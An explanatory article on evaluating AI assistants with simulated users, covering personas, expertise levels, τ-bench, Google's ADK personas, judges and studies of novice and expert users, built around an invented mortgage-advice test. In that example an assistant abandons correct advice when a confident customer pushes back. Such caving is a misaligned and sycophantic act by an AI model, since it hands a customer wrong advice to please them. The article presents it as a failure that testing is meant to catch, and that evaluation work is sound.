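# Testing AI assistants with simulated expert and novice users

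## How an assistant is tested with simulated users

In simulated-user testing, a second language model plays the customer in a conversation with an AI assistant, and a judge (a program, another model or a person) scores the conversation afterwards. Companies use the method mostly before release, on assistants that handle support requests or give advice, because they can run hundreds of conversations without testing on real customers. Researchers use it to compare models.

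The *simulated user* is the language model that plays the customer. Its instructions include a *persona*, a private description of who the customer is, what they know and how they behave. A test team can change the persona and keep the problem the same to see how the assistant handles a customer who has never owned a home and one who used to sell mortgages.

In an invented example, a retail bank wants to put an assistant on its website and expects customers to ask whether they should overpay the mortgage or save the money. The test customer owes £120,000 at a fixed rate of 5%, with a year of the fixed deal left, and has £15,000 in a savings account that pays 3.5%. On the rates alone, overpaying is better. But the bank lets customers repay only 10% of the balance (£12,000 here) each year for free, and takes an early repayment charge of 3% on anything above that. The £15,000 is also the household's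 only savings, and the household spends £2,500 a month.

The testers decide on the correct answer before they run anything: the customer should keep three months' spending, £7,500, as emergency savings and overpay with at most the other £7,500, which incurs no charge. Overpaying with the full £15,000 would leave nothing for a broken boiler. The last £3,000 would also incur £90 in charges, to gain about £45 over the year (ignoring tax). The assistant can look up the bank's products and charges but not this customer's accounts, so it has to ask the customer about them.

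### Why a fixed list of questions fails

The older way to test a model is to give it a list of questions and compare its answers with reference answers. This works for a single question such as "What is the early repayment charge?", but not for a longer conversation, because the customer's second message depends on the assistant's reply. If a customer asks whether to overpay their mortgage or save, one version of the bank's assistant might ask for the mortgage rate and the amount saved. Another might ask only for the rate, and a third might recommend overpaying without asking anything. A scripted second message of "5%, and I have £15,000" fits the first reply, is slightly odd after the second and makes no sense after the third.

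Developers of testing tools say they simulate users mainly because a fixed script can't adapt to what the assistant does. *User simulation*, the documentation for a feature of Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK, a toolkit for building assistants), gives the example of an assistant that needs two values and may ask for them together or one at a time. In *Announcing User Simulation in ADK Evaluation*, Melnyk and Sangameswaran (2025) complain that scripts break at the slightest change in the assistant's behaviour. The computer scientist Zhou Yu adds in *From AI Agent Demo to Production* that reference answers also become outdated, since an account balance, for example, may be different every minute.

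One alternative to a live simulated user is to record the user's side of one good conversation and replay it to every assistant. *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which the user's requirements change during the conversation, compared the two methods. Replaying made very little difference on average. Over the same 200 test cases, models passed 36.5% with a live simulated user and 35.0% with a replayed one.

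The individual verdicts were much less stable. Chen and colleagues chose pairs of models in which one had passed a scenario and the other had failed it, each in conversation with its own live simulated user. When they gave the failing model the user messages from the passing model's conversation, 45.8% of the failures turned into passes. When they gave the passing model the messages from the failing model's conversation, 54.2% of the passes turned into failures. Only 3.6% of verdicts flipped when a model received user messages from its own earlier run. The flip rates between models apply only to pairs that disagreed to begin with, not to all verdicts. Still, they show that a recorded script is shaped by the assistant it came from, so a team using it to compare two other assistants is partly measuring which of them behaves more like the original.

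*Open Tabular Insight Extraction* (2026) identifies replicability as an advantage of fixed inputs, since everyone can run exactly the same test again. Human testers react naturally, but they are slow and expensive, and no two groups are alike. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) spent around $10,000 to collect 909 conversations between people and assistants. Simulated users are meant to provide similar reactions at a cost closer to that of fixed inputs.

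### One test from start to finish

Testing assistants with simulated users became common with *τ-bench* ("tau-bench"; Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of customer-service tasks. It has 115 tasks in an online shop and 50 at an airline. GPT-4 played the customers. The assistant under test had to follow a policy document and could use tools to read and change a database of orders or bookings.

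A test begins with a task and the customer's private facts. In one τ-bench task, the simulated user plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop will allow only the return or only the exchange, she wants whichever saves her more money. Yao and colleagues included this preference for scoring, since they wrote each instruction so that only one final state of the database could be right. They also ran every shop task more than 40 times to check for ambiguities.

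The limits of the customer's knowledge matter just as much. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) extends τ-bench to a fictional bank. In one of its tasks, a customer wants to close a credit card because of its annual fee. The simulated user should accept a one-year fee waiver if the assistant offers it but must never ask for one, because this customer doesn't know that waivers exist. A simulated user who asked would be doing the assistant's job. The same applies to the early repayment charge in the mortgage case. An expert customer may well ask whether there is one, but the 3% figure is not on the customer's fact sheet, so the assistant has to find it.

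The tester then gives the simulated customer a persona, which has two properties that are easy to confuse. *Expertise level* is how much the customer is supposed to know about the subject. For example, a novice has never heard of an early repayment charge, while an expert asks how much of the balance they can repay before it applies. *Persona detail* is how much the description specifies. A novice can be described in one line ("you are new to mortgages") or in a full page on which terms they know, how they write and what they do when confused. For comparison, testers often also run a *neutral user* with the same task and facts but no persona.

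The opening message is usually fixed. In the bank test, the novice and the expert might both begin with exactly the same words, "I've got some money put by, should I overpay my mortgage or save it?" *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that gives an assistant the same tasks through different personas, also reuses the assistant's first reply in five of its six subject areas. Every persona continues from that saved reply, so later differences can't come from a lucky first answer. The drawback is that the first reply can't show any adaptation to the user, who hasn't revealed anything yet. In the sixth area, mathematics tutoring, the simulated student writes the opening message in character.

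From there the two models take turns, with the simulated user responding to what the assistant wrote. Test designers differ over how much freedom to give the simulated user. Shi and colleagues set rules for the moments that affect the score and let the model improvise the rest. For example, if the assistant freezes all three debit cards, the simulated user has to reveal that one has turned up in a jacket pocket. Chen and colleagues use a model to read the assistant's reply, fixed rules to choose what the customer does next, and a model to put that into words. When they instead gave a model the whole scenario and let it decide what to disclose, it often ended the conversation early or let side issues crowd out the final question. Some control therefore seems necessary, at least when a test depends on the user revealing particular facts at particular moments.

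The conversation ends when the simulated user produces an agreed stop signal or when it reaches a limit on turns. ADK's default limit is 20 exchanges, while the simulator in Google Cloud's *Simulate agent behavior* stops after five. Five may be too few for the mortgage question, because a customer who gives one fact per message could use them all before the assistant knows enough to give advice. The tester would then be partly to blame for the failure. Deng and colleagues sensibly record natural endings, endings caused by the limit and technical errors separately.

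The judge comes last. *Task success* is whether the assistant reached the correct outcome or gave the required content. In τ-bench, a program decides this by multiplying two values, each 0 or 1: whether the final database matches the correct one, and whether the assistant's messages contain the required information (for Mei Davis, the two amounts she could save). This is fast and objective, but an assistant can get a full score despite poor service, for example by processing the right return without asking the customer to confirm it, as the shop's policy requires. An assistant can also fail despite serving the customer well. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes how the company's Opus 4.5 model "failed" a flight-booking task in τ-bench's successor by finding a loophole in the policy that left the customer better off.

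Advice rarely produces a database entry to check, so the bank would need a model or a person to grade the conversation against written criteria. Deng and colleagues also score *needs satisfaction*, which is whether the assistant met the customer's stated requests and preferences about how they wanted help. For example, a correct answer full of jargon completes the task but doesn't meet the needs of a novice who asked for plain language.

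Because both models vary from run to run, one conversation per task is weak evidence. Yao and colleagues introduced a measure called pass^k, the chance that an assistant succeeds in all *k* separate attempts at the same task. In 2024, GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was about 25%.

### Who may see what

The procedure depends on giving each party different information. The table divides the roles as Deng and colleagues did, with entries for the invented bank.

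| Party | Sees | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | The conversation; the bank's products, charges and rules | Replies to the customer |
| Simulated user | The conversation; the customer's fact sheet; the persona | Customer messages, or a decision to stop |
| Judge of task success | The conversation; the correct answer and its criteria | A score for the advice |
| Judge of needs satisfaction | The conversation; a list of the persona's needs, with criteria | A verdict on each need the customer expressed |
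| Auditor of the simulated user | The conversation; the fact sheet; the persona | A report on whether the simulated user kept to its role and facts |

The assistant must not see the persona, because real customers arrive without one. Suppose its instructions included the line "first-time buyer, embarrassed to ask what terms mean". It would explain every term, and the test would show only that it can follow an instruction. The bank wants to know whether the assistant can tell that a customer needs terms explained from a message like "sorry, what's a fixed deal?" The fact sheet must also be hidden from the assistant. As Dou and colleagues point out, an assistant that already had the user's information could complete the task without engaging with the user at all. A bank assistant that had the £15,000 and the monthly spending from the start would never need to ask about emergency savings, and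 failing to ask is probably the most likely way to get this question wrong.

Some information also has to be hidden from the simulated user. Deng and colleagues withhold reference answers and scoring criteria, since any information the simulated user has can slip into its messages. Shi and colleagues warn that many simulators reveal later events or outcomes to the assistant in this way and become "unwitting oracles". In τ-bench, the simulated user cannot see the assistant's database look-ups, just as a customer on a website could not.

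### The loop in symbols

Dou and colleagues give a compact notation for all this, which works just as well with simpler letters. Write $U$ for the simulated user, $A$ for the assistant and $R$ for the rater, which is their word for the judge. At turn $t$ the user's message $u_t$ and the assistant's reply $a_t$ are

$$u_t \sim U(\cdot \mid I_u, S_u, H_{t-1})$$

$$a_t \sim A(\cdot \mid I_a, H_{t-1}, u_t)$$

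The sign $\sim$ means that each message is drawn at random from the model's possible next messages, some of which are likelier than others. $I_u$ is the user's information, $S_u$ the user's message style and $I_a$ the assistant's information. The history $H_{t-1}$ contains every pair of messages through the previous turn. After the last turn, $T$, the rater $R$ scores either the whole history $H_T$ or a result taken from it, such as the final recommendation.

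In the bank test, $I_u$ contains the fact sheet and whatever the persona knows about mortgages, so expertise level belongs mainly there. Short, hesitant messages belong to $S_u$. The information asymmetry is the difference between $I_u$ and $I_a$. Messages from a fixed list don't depend on the current history $H_{t-1}$, which includes the assistant's last reply. Scripted messages are written without it, and replayed messages were written in response to someone else's conversation.

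### Current practice

τ-bench has grown since 2024. It now also covers telephone support, where the customer has tools of their own and the assistant must talk them through a repair. Its tasks are still imperfect: according to *J-tau* (2026), which presents a Japanese version, some remain unsolvable or have no single right outcome even after revision.

Companies now routinely test their assistants with simulated users. DoorDash, a delivery company, builds simulated customers from past support transcripts and runs more than 200 conversations in under five minutes whenever it changes its support chatbot (Warne, Gong and colleagues, 2026, *A simulation and evaluation flywheel to develop LLM chatbots at scale*). Nubank, a digital bank with 135 million customers, also uses simulated customers. *Simulation-Maxxing* (Rajpal and Gupta, 2026) describes one, a designer ordering her first credit card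 who writes in curt single lines. Her made-up address and card number stay the same whenever the assistant looks her up.

Smaller teams can use existing tools to run this loop. Strands Agents' *Simulate realistic users to evaluate multi-turn AI agents in Strands Evals* describes one such tool, in which expertise level is one field in the customer's profile, alongside patience and communication style. In ADK, a developer provides an opening message, a short plan of what the customer wants and a persona. The persona can be a full custom description or the name of a ready-made one, such as NOVICE.

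## What a persona specifies

The word "novice" specifies roughly how much a simulated customer knows, but not whether the customer trusts the assistant or brings up their savings unprompted. If the tester leaves these details open, the language model will fill them in. A persona for the bank test has seven parts.

| Part | In the mortgage conversation | Does "expert" or "novice" settle it? |
|---|---|---|
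| Knowledge | Which terms and rules the customer understands | Roughly, but not which ones |
| Goals | Whether the customer mainly wants to save interest or feel secure | No |
| Disclosure | Whether the customer mentions the £15,000 before the assistant asks | Partly |
| Communication style | Length, tone and wording of messages | Only the vocabulary |
| Trust | Whether the customer accepts advice without reasons | No |
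| Reaction to errors | Whether the customer notices a false statement, and objects | Noticing, but not objecting |
| Stopping | What has to happen before the customer leaves | No |

Disclosure is the easiest part of a persona to get wrong. A novice who leaves out the £15,000 because they don't realise it matters will give the figure as soon as the assistant asks. An expert who leaves it out because they don't like telling a chatbot about their money may first want to know why the assistant needs it.

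The user's goal usually belongs with the task rather than the persona, because changing the goal can change the right answer. There is no standard list of what a persona should include. Zhang, Ling and colleagues use seven adjustable personality dimensions in *From Business Metrics to Behavioral Personas*. The software package *adk-eval 1.0.0*, documented on docs.rs, has separate settings for expertise (novice, intermediate or expert) and verbosity, so a tester can create a terse novice or a long-winded one.

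### Google's ready-made personas

ADK, Google's toolkit, has three ready-made personas, each a fixed combination of five behaviours.

| Behaviour | EXPERT | NOVICE | EVALUATOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offering details | Volunteers them | States the goal and waits for questions | Volunteers them |
| Answering questions | Relevant ones only | All of them | Relevant ones only |
| Correcting the assistant's inaccuracies | Yes | No | No |
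| Troubleshooting the assistant's errors | Once | Never | Never |
| Tone | Professional | Conversational | Conversational |

In the bank test, EXPERT would probably give the mortgage balance, both interest rates and the amount saved in a single message. If the assistant then asked for something irrelevant, such as the customer's job title, EXPERT wouldn't answer. NOVICE would say only that they want to do something sensible with the money, then answer whatever the assistant asked, including the question about the job title.

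Suppose the assistant now claims that fixed-rate mortgages never carry an early repayment charge. EXPERT should object. NOVICE lets it pass, so the mistake will end up in the final advice unless the assistant catches it. If the assistant's search for the charge fails, EXPERT might suggest another search term, but only once, while NOVICE wouldn't try to help.

EVALUATOR volunteers information like EXPERT and, like NOVICE, doesn't correct the assistant's mistakes. This is convenient for scoring because the assistant gets the facts quickly but no help fixing its errors.

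All five behaviours concern conduct, and none mentions a subject area. In an example from Allen's *How to Evaluate Live & Voice Agents in ADK* (2026), NOVICE plays a patient who confirms his name and date of birth on the phone and then hears when his appointment is. The call requires hardly any specialist knowledge. Allen explains that the label there makes the caller share only high-level goals and wait for questions.

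EXPERT has the opposite problem, because it needs knowledge that the five behaviours don't supply. To object to the false claim about early repayment charges, the simulated user must know how fixed-rate mortgages work. Unless the tester includes this knowledge in the instructions, the model relies on what it learned in training, which may be out of date or true only in another country.

The table also leaves out trust and when the user stops. In ADK, the simulated user ends the conversation once it has completed the plan of what the customer wants, so EXPERT and NOVICE both stay until the plan is complete. Real novices might well leave earlier, for reasons such as embarrassment or wrongly thinking they have their answer. To simulate that, a tester has to write a custom persona.

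### Checking that the simulated user behaves as instructed

Each behaviour in ADK has a list of instructions for the simulated user and a list of *violation rubrics* for a judge. Each rubric describes a way of breaking the behaviour, and if even one is true of a message, the simulated user has failed to follow the behaviour. In the documentation's example, the instructions for an impatient customer are to keep responses under 10 words and leave out polite phrases. The matching rubrics are that the response is over 10 words and that it is overly polite. Rubrics need careful wording. In this example, a message of exactly 10 words breaks the length instruction but doesn't match the length rubric.

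According to ADK's *Evaluation Criteria*, the simulated user's opening message must match the fixed one, and a judge model decides whether each later message follows the plan and the persona. The score is the share of messages that pass. If a simulated customer sends eight messages and one fails, the score is 0.875.

A single failed message can make the whole conversation useless as a test. For example, if the novice asks about early repayment charges before the assistant has mentioned them, the novice has done the assistant's job. The example configuration therefore sensibly sets the pass mark at 1.0. The tester also needs a rubric about knowledge, such as "The user mentions early repayment charges before the assistant does," because a rubric about tone or message length would miss this kind of failure.

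### Profiles that list what the user knows

In *Clarify User Expertise*, Cao and Huang (2026) specify their simulated users' knowledge concept by concept. They wanted to build an assistant that finds out how much a user knows before it answers, so they needed users whose level they already knew.

The profiles follow the five stages of skill acquisition that Stuart and Hubert Dreyfus published in 1980: novice, advanced beginner, competent, proficient and expert. A novice knows facts and definitions, applies rules regardless of the situation and is easily overwhelmed. A competent person makes a deliberate plan to sort what matters from what doesn't. A proficient person sees what matters immediately but still works out the solution step by step, while an expert no longer needs to work it out.

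The profile is the same for every question, but the list of concepts is not. For each question, a model draws up a graph of the concepts someone needs in order to understand the answer, and gives each concept $c$ a minimum level $m(c)$ from 1 (novice) to 5 (expert). A simulated user at level $l$ knows the concepts

$$K_l = \{c : m(c) \le l\}$$

and must not show any knowledge of the others. For the mortgage question, "interest" might be at level 1 and "early repayment charge" at level 2, so a novice would know only the first. The unknown concepts are still in the simulated user's instructions, by name. The model has to act as if it didn't know them, which is harder than really not knowing them.

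Cao and Huang add personality and decision-making style as separate layers, so two novices can behave differently. Each level also has its own typical way of refusing to answer a question. However, the five profiles themselves still mix knowledge with conduct. For example, the novice is emotionally detached and the expert is fully involved. That fits the Dreyfus model better than it fits a bank, where a first-time buyer may know nothing about mortgages but care a great deal about getting theirs right.

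The study first tested whether a model could tell a user's level of expertise from the question alone. GPT-4o judged 50 questions from each of two sets, five times per question. Its agreement with itself, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.41 for the first set and 0.31 for the second. It answered "unknown" in 28% of cases for the first set and 83% for the second. These results are unsurprising, since a beginner can paste a question full of jargon from a website.

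The new assistant, PASSING, asks one or two questions before it answers. In one example, a user asks why telescopes with large apertures can detect fainter objects. PASSING asks whether they know how light-gathering power differs from magnification, and the user replies that they had always thought a bigger aperture was mainly for zooming in. PASSING then asks how they would collect more rainwater. It classifies the user as an advanced beginner and explains that doubling the aperture's width roughly quadruples the light it collects.

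PASSING identified the simulated user's level correctly in 77% to 87% of conversations, depending on the model and question set. Methods that didn't ask the user anything were correct in 16% to 22%, about the same as guessing among five levels. Cao and Huang had also used practice conversations to develop strategies for what to ask and how to ask it. With either set of strategies removed, accuracy was still 66% to 77%, so most of the gain probably came from asking questions at all.

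On a five-point scale, simulated users rated PASSING's answers 0.2 to 0.8 points more comprehensible than those of the strongest rival method, which estimates a user's level from past conversations. When people played the users, the difference was 1.2 to 1.3 points.

Across both models and question sets, PASSING recognised 64 of 66 simulated novices but only 35 of 66 simulated experts, and it classed most of the other experts as proficient. A proficient person is defined as reasoning step by step, while an expert relies on intuition. That difference is probably almost invisible in two short messages about a science question. Similarly, a bank that writes personas for five levels of mortgage customer may get transcripts with only three or four distinguishable levels.

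The test was also easier than it would be with real users. PASSING fills in a form with five headings (such as what the person knows and how they decide), and the simulated users' profiles have the same five headings. The human participants were ten graduate students in computer science and AI, who each played all five levels from the same profiles instead of acting as themselves. PASSING identified the level they were playing in 56% to 77% of conversations.

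### Varying temperament instead of expertise

In *Evaluating Conversational Agents with Persona-driven User Simulations based on Large Language Models*, Gromada, Kasicka and colleagues (2025) at the telecoms company Orange varied how each simulated customer behaved while keeping the customer the same. They tested SalesBot 2.0, an assistant that sells phones and tries to add accessories or a more expensive phone to the sale. A language model invented 100 Polish customers and wrote four versions of each, combining high or low assertiveness with high or low precision about their needs. All 400 versions talked to each of 13 configurations of the bot, and the 5,200 conversations cost about $70.

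One simulated customer is Barbara Witkowska, a 42-year-old pharmacy owner from Gdynia who wants a new phone. When she is assertive and precise, she demands a Samsung S23+ with 256GB of storage for at most 300 złoty a month, and rejects alternatives that aren't secure enough. When she is neither, she wants a "safe phone" with "easy payments" and welcomes suggestions.

A judge model rated customer satisfaction out of 5 for the ordinary bot and for four configurations that offered matching accessories. These are the averages for the ordinary bot:

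| | Precise needs | Vague needs |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive | 2.26 | 3.53 |
| Unassertive | 4.09 | 4.43 |

Offering accessories made no significant difference: the average score over all customers was 3.58 without the offers and between 3.48 and 3.56 with them. The customer's temperament moved the score by more than two points, so a company could make its bot look much better or worse by changing the mix of customers. Precise needs lowered satisfaction by 1.27 points among assertive customers but by only 0.34 among unassertive ones, so a test with only unassertive customers would have missed most of the effect.

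Some of that dissatisfaction may have come from the personas. The model that wrote them relied on its own memory of the phone market, and Gromada and colleagues report that simulated customers sometimes insisted on outdated phones. An assertive customer who demands a specific phone that the shop doesn't sell will be unhappy with any bot.

Barbara's profile also shows how hard it is to change only one part of a persona. Her use of technology is "average" in all four versions, but making her needs precise also makes her sound like an expert. She asks for "Knox security" or "Android Enterprise", which an average phone owner may never have heard of. Gromada and colleagues also found the reverse problem, in which some customers with vague needs had goals that were too specific.

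Three human raters scored how well the simulated users followed their instructions in 104 conversations, all based on Barbara and one other customer. They gave full marks in 89% of ratings for the customer's background, but in only 57% for the scenario, which contains the requirements and the reactions to offers. It is easier for a model to present a background, such as being a pharmacist from Gdynia, than to turn down offers as that customer would.

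### The bank's novice, written three ways

The bank can describe its novice at three levels of detail. The fact sheet and the opening message stay the same. The shortest version is a label:

> You are new to mortgages.

Here the model has to invent almost everything. In one conversation the customer may ask what a fixed deal is, and in the next they may understand fixed deals but never have thought about emergency savings. They may offer all the figures immediately or none of them. A new version of the assistant may then score worse only because it was tested with a more difficult novice. Models also tend to play a cooperative customer when the instructions don't specify how the customer behaves, which makes the test easier than it should be.

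The second version lists behaviours, much as Google's personas do:

> You are new to mortgages. Say what you want to decide, and give figures only when the assistant asks for them. Answer every question, even if you can't see why it matters. If you don't understand a word, ask once what it means. If the explanation doesn't help, say "ok" and carry on. Believe what the assistant tells you. Write one or two short, informal sentences at a time. Leave once the assistant has told you what to do with the money.

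The persona now specifies most of the customer's conduct, including when to trust the assistant and when to stop, and a judge can check most of it from the transcript. The choice of which words the customer doesn't understand is still left to the model, and the third behaviour depends entirely on that choice. If the model treats "early repayment charge" as an ordinary phrase, this novice will never ask about it, and the bank won't learn whether its assistant can explain it.

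The third version keeps the behaviours and adds two lists:

> You know:
>
> - You pay interest on the mortgage and earn interest on savings.
> - 5% is more than 3.5%.
> - Your monthly payment stays the same until next year.
>
> You don't know:
>
> - what a "fixed deal" is
> - that the bank may charge you for repaying early
> - that people usually keep a few months' spending in savings
> - that it can be hard to get money back once you've paid it into the mortgage

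The fact sheet says that the customer has a year of the fixed deal left, but a novice who doesn't know the term "fixed deal" can't volunteer that. The fact sheet for this novice should instead say that the payment stays the same until next year, so that the assistant has to work out what that means.

Even this version doesn't specify any false beliefs, like the telescope user's idea that a bigger aperture is for zooming in, so the model could play a customer who has no opinion about early repayment or one who is convinced that it's always free. It also doesn't specify whether the customer understands the charge as soon as the assistant explains it or needs to hear it again two messages later.

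## What expert and novice users each put to the test

A test can show whether an assistant does something well only if the user's behavior requires the assistant to do it. For example, if a user states their monthly spending up front, the test can't show whether the assistant would have asked about it, and if the user never questions the advice, the test can't show whether the assistant can defend it. Experts and novices require different things of the assistant, which is the main reason to test with both.

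A customer who knows mortgages volunteers the right figures and uses the right terms, so the assistant has much less to work out before answering. It then has to get the exact rule right, give its reasons and deal with exceptions. When the customer disputes something, the assistant has to work out who is right and either correct itself or hold its position.

A novice asks vague questions and leaves out facts they don't know are relevant, so the assistant has to work out what to ask. It also has to use words the novice understands, because the novice may not say when a term is unfamiliar. Above all, it has to be right without help, since the novice is unlikely to notice a mistake. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) describes similar difficulties among novices who use language models for machine learning, who struggle to ask good questions, pick out the relevant results and check the answers.

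The simplest prediction from this argument is that the same assistant's performance will depend on who is asking. Chong, Abichandani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* with one expert and one non-expert persona, both general enough to use with any task. GPT-4.1 played both users, and the tasks included flight bookings from τ-bench's successor.

On the easier flight tasks, five of the six assistants did equally well with either user when only the best of 20 attempts counted. On average, though, GPT-4.1 completed 95% of the required steps with the expert and 82% with the non-expert, and Mistral Nemo, a small model, fell from 87% to 49%. GPT-4o did better with the non-expert, completing 86% of the steps compared with 79% with the expert, so a non-expert doesn't always make the task harder.

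The choice of user also changed which model scored higher. On a score from 0 to 1 that rewards early progress, Mistral Nemo beat GPT-4o mini with the expert (0.97 to 0.85) but lost with the novice (0.67 to 0.73). Both models are old, but a company choosing between them on expert conversations alone would have picked the one that was slower to help novices.

I would be wary of rewarding speed with novices, though. In one reminder task with the non-expert, Mistral Nemo used its tools immediately and asked for clarification afterwards, while GPT-5 asked first. Both finished with the same progress, but Mistral Nemo scored 0.88 and GPT-5 scored 0.61. In the mortgage test, the bank wants the assistant to ask first.

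### The same mortgage question, asked twice

Suppose the bank tests one version of its assistant with both personas. The personas share the same facts and opening message, and the assistant gives both the same first reply, asking for the mortgage balance, the amount saved and both interest rates.

In their second message, the expert gives all four figures. They add the time left on the fixed deal and their monthly spending, say they have no other savings, and ask how much they can overpay before the early repayment charge applies. The assistant looks up the rule, answers correctly and recommends keeping £7,500 and overpaying with the rest. If the conversation ended here, the assistant would pass.

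The assistant fails at the expert's third message. "Overpaying with the whole £15,000 gains me £225 over the year," the expert writes, "and the charge is only £90. Why not put it all in?" The assistant had the right answer but drops it in response to this confident calculation, and agrees that overpaying with everything makes sense because the customer would still be £135 better off. The sums are correct, but the advice is wrong because the customer would gain more (£180) by stopping at the free limit of £12,000, and putting in everything would leave no emergency savings.

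In the second message, the novice answers only the four questions. This time the assistant fails in its reply to that message. It recommends a £12,000 overpayment, "the maximum within your ERC-free allowance", without asking whether the customer has other savings or how much they spend. The remaining £3,000 would last this household about five weeks.

The novice then asks what "ERC-free" means. The assistant explains that it is the proportion of capital the novice can redeem without penalty. The novice writes "ok, thanks" and leaves without understanding the term or the risk.

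Each conversation reveals a failure that the other doesn't. The expert mentioned the monthly spending before the assistant needed to ask, and the novice doesn't know enough to argue about £225 and £90. To fix the failure with the expert, the developers have to work on how the assistant responds to challenges. To fix the one with the novice, they could require the assistant to ask about other savings before it recommends an amount. This comparison depends on the simulated novice holding back what a real novice wouldn't say, which is difficult for language models.

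### Whether real customers differ in these ways

What people write when they ask for financial advice affects the advice they get. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 US adults to write requests about spending, saving and investing. The researchers replaced the financial details in each request with those of a simulated person and sent the request to GPT-5.2, repeating this for every year of the simulated person's life.

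The model recommended holding less in shares when the request came from someone with low financial literacy. Simulated people who followed the advice given to the high-literacy group were about 5% wealthier at age 60 than those who followed the advice given to the low-literacy group. This suggests that a bank can't judge its assistant from well-informed requests alone, although the advice to the low-literacy group wasn't necessarily wrong, since some of them may have asked for something safer.

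*I don't know anything about laptops!* (Schott, Hienert and colleagues, 2026) compares novice and expert shoppers more directly. The researchers asked 251 people in the UK and US to imagine that their laptop had stopped working and to talk to Cleo, a scripted adviser. Participants rated their own knowledge of laptops from 1 to 7. The 125 who chose 4 or lower counted as novices and the other 126 as experts.

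Cleo asked what they would use the laptop for, then went through features such as memory and storage. Each participant used one of four versions. The plainest gave only specifications, such as 8–16 GB of memory. The others added a category ("entry-level to mid-range"), a sentence explaining what memory does, or both. Participants then rated, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that they had learned something about laptops:

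| | Specifications only | With categories | With explanations | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 2.86 | 2.87 | 3.73 | 3.97 |
| Experts | 2.87 | 2.86 | 3.14 | 3.20 |

Explanations clearly helped the novices. The differences among experts were not significant, although with only 30 to 35 experts per version, the study could have missed a small effect. So a test with expert personas alone would probably not reveal that an adviser explains too little.

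An answer can look simple without helping a novice. Novices rated categories without explanations 2.97 out of 5 for helpfulness, while experts rated them 4.04. "Mid-range" is useful to someone who already knows the range. Similarly, the bank's assistant won't help a novice by describing 3% as a fairly low early repayment charge.

Schott and colleagues also asked what other information would have helped. Confusion about technical terms and features, which showed where Cleo was hard to understand, came up in 49% of novices' answers and 15% of experts'. Experts more often wanted details that Cleo had left out, such as price, brand or weight (36%, against 12% of novices).

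The novices were also poor judges of whether the advice was right. Asked how accurate Cleo's recommendations were, 53 novices and 13 experts answered "I don't know". The novices and experts who did give a rating averaged 3.8 and 3.9 out of 5, respectively. A bank that relied on novices' satisfaction scores would learn little about whether its advice was correct. Because Cleo followed a script, the study can't show whether novices leave out important facts or whether experts argue with bad advice.

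*Show Me How* (Bhattacharya, Vanherwegen and Verbert, 2025) provides better evidence about how people question an assistant. The study's GPT-4 Turbo chatbot explained a patient's predicted risk of heart disease and suggested ways to reduce it. The 34 participants played the patient and used the chatbot to answer questions about the causes of the risk and the effect of possible changes.

The 20 "informed" users scored about 19% higher than the 14 novices. They asked more follow-up questions, and one asked about the function of a ballpoint pen to see how the chatbot would react. Novices mostly thanked the chatbot or agreed with it. The screen also had interactive charts, which 65% of informed users but only 29% of novices used to check the recommendations.

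In the study by Bhattacharya and colleagues, "novice" means someone with little or no experience of chatbots. All the participants were chosen because they already knew something about heart disease from a patient's point of view, so the informed users' caution may have come from knowing how chatbots go wrong. One of them mentioned hearing about ChatGPT giving plausible medical advice that was completely wrong.

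The bank's personas should specify experience with chatbots separately from knowledge of mortgages, or the tester will end up treating every mortgage expert as a sceptic. A retired mortgage adviser who has never used a chatbot might accept an answer that a first-time buyer who uses one every day would question.

### When novices sound like experts

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?*, studied 13 users of a business data platform, of whom five were novices, four were intermediates and four were experts. Each used an AI assistant to answer two sets of eight questions from the platform's certification exams, with ten minutes for each set. For one set, the assistant adapted its answers to the person's expertise.

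Novices and intermediates used the assistant mainly to learn, while experts used it mainly to check what they already thought. Li and colleagues also observed that experts were more likely to recognise and ignore the assistant's false statements. They don't give a count, and four experts are too few to confirm this, but it agrees with earlier research they cite.

Surprisingly, novices' questions were almost twice as long as experts' and contained more of the platform's technical terms, an average of 1.97 against 1.22. A language model that rated the writers' expertise from 0 (novice) to 2 (expert) gave the novices 0.67 and the experts 0.44. This was because novices often copied the exam question word for word, despite instructions not to.

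In the platform's ordinary records, by contrast, experts' questions contained more technical terms than intermediates' did. An assistant that learned from those records to treat technical language as a sign of expertise would have given the exam's novices short answers full of jargon.

The same could easily happen at the bank. A first-time buyer might paste in a sentence from a comparison website, such as "Should I use my ERC-free allowance before my fix ends?" The bank's simulated novice writes short, vague messages, so it would never test this. The bank needs another simulated novice who opens with a copied question and then can't explain it.

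Novices don't always benefit from longer explanations. The adapted assistant gave them more examples and step-by-step directions, but under time pressure the 13 participants found its answers slightly harder to understand than the ordinary ones (3.46 against 3.61 out of 5). Four of the novices later compared pairs of answers without a time limit, and found the adapted answer easier to understand 86% of the time. A novice choosing a mortgage may need quite different answers depending on how much time they have.

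### A scripted contrast in a simulated kitchen

With simulated users, a tester can vary the user and hold almost everything else constant. In *Interactive Visual Gym* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026), assistants watch images of a simulated kitchen and advise a simulated cook. The paper shows two pairs of runs. Within each pair, the recipe, kitchen, assistant, random seed and scheduled events are the same, but one cook is a novice with low skill and high trust in AI, and the other is an expert with high skill and low trust.

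In the first pair, GPT-6 Astra helped the novice and the expert make a burrito. The novice asked what to start with and kept asking for the next step, so the assistant had to put the whole recipe in order and explain it. The expert got on with the cooking and asked only to be told when the rice was done. The assistant told the expert to plate the steak after they had already done so, and apologised for the late warning. A novice who waits for each instruction is less likely to reveal that an assistant is slow.

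In the second pair, Gemini 3.8 Flash helped the users make fish and chips. It told the expert that they had gone to the cheese crate, and the expert replied that they were heading for the potatoes. The novice also wanted to fetch potatoes, but gave in after two urgent warnings about the fryer and went to empty it. The expert finished in 346 simulation time steps and the novice in 594.

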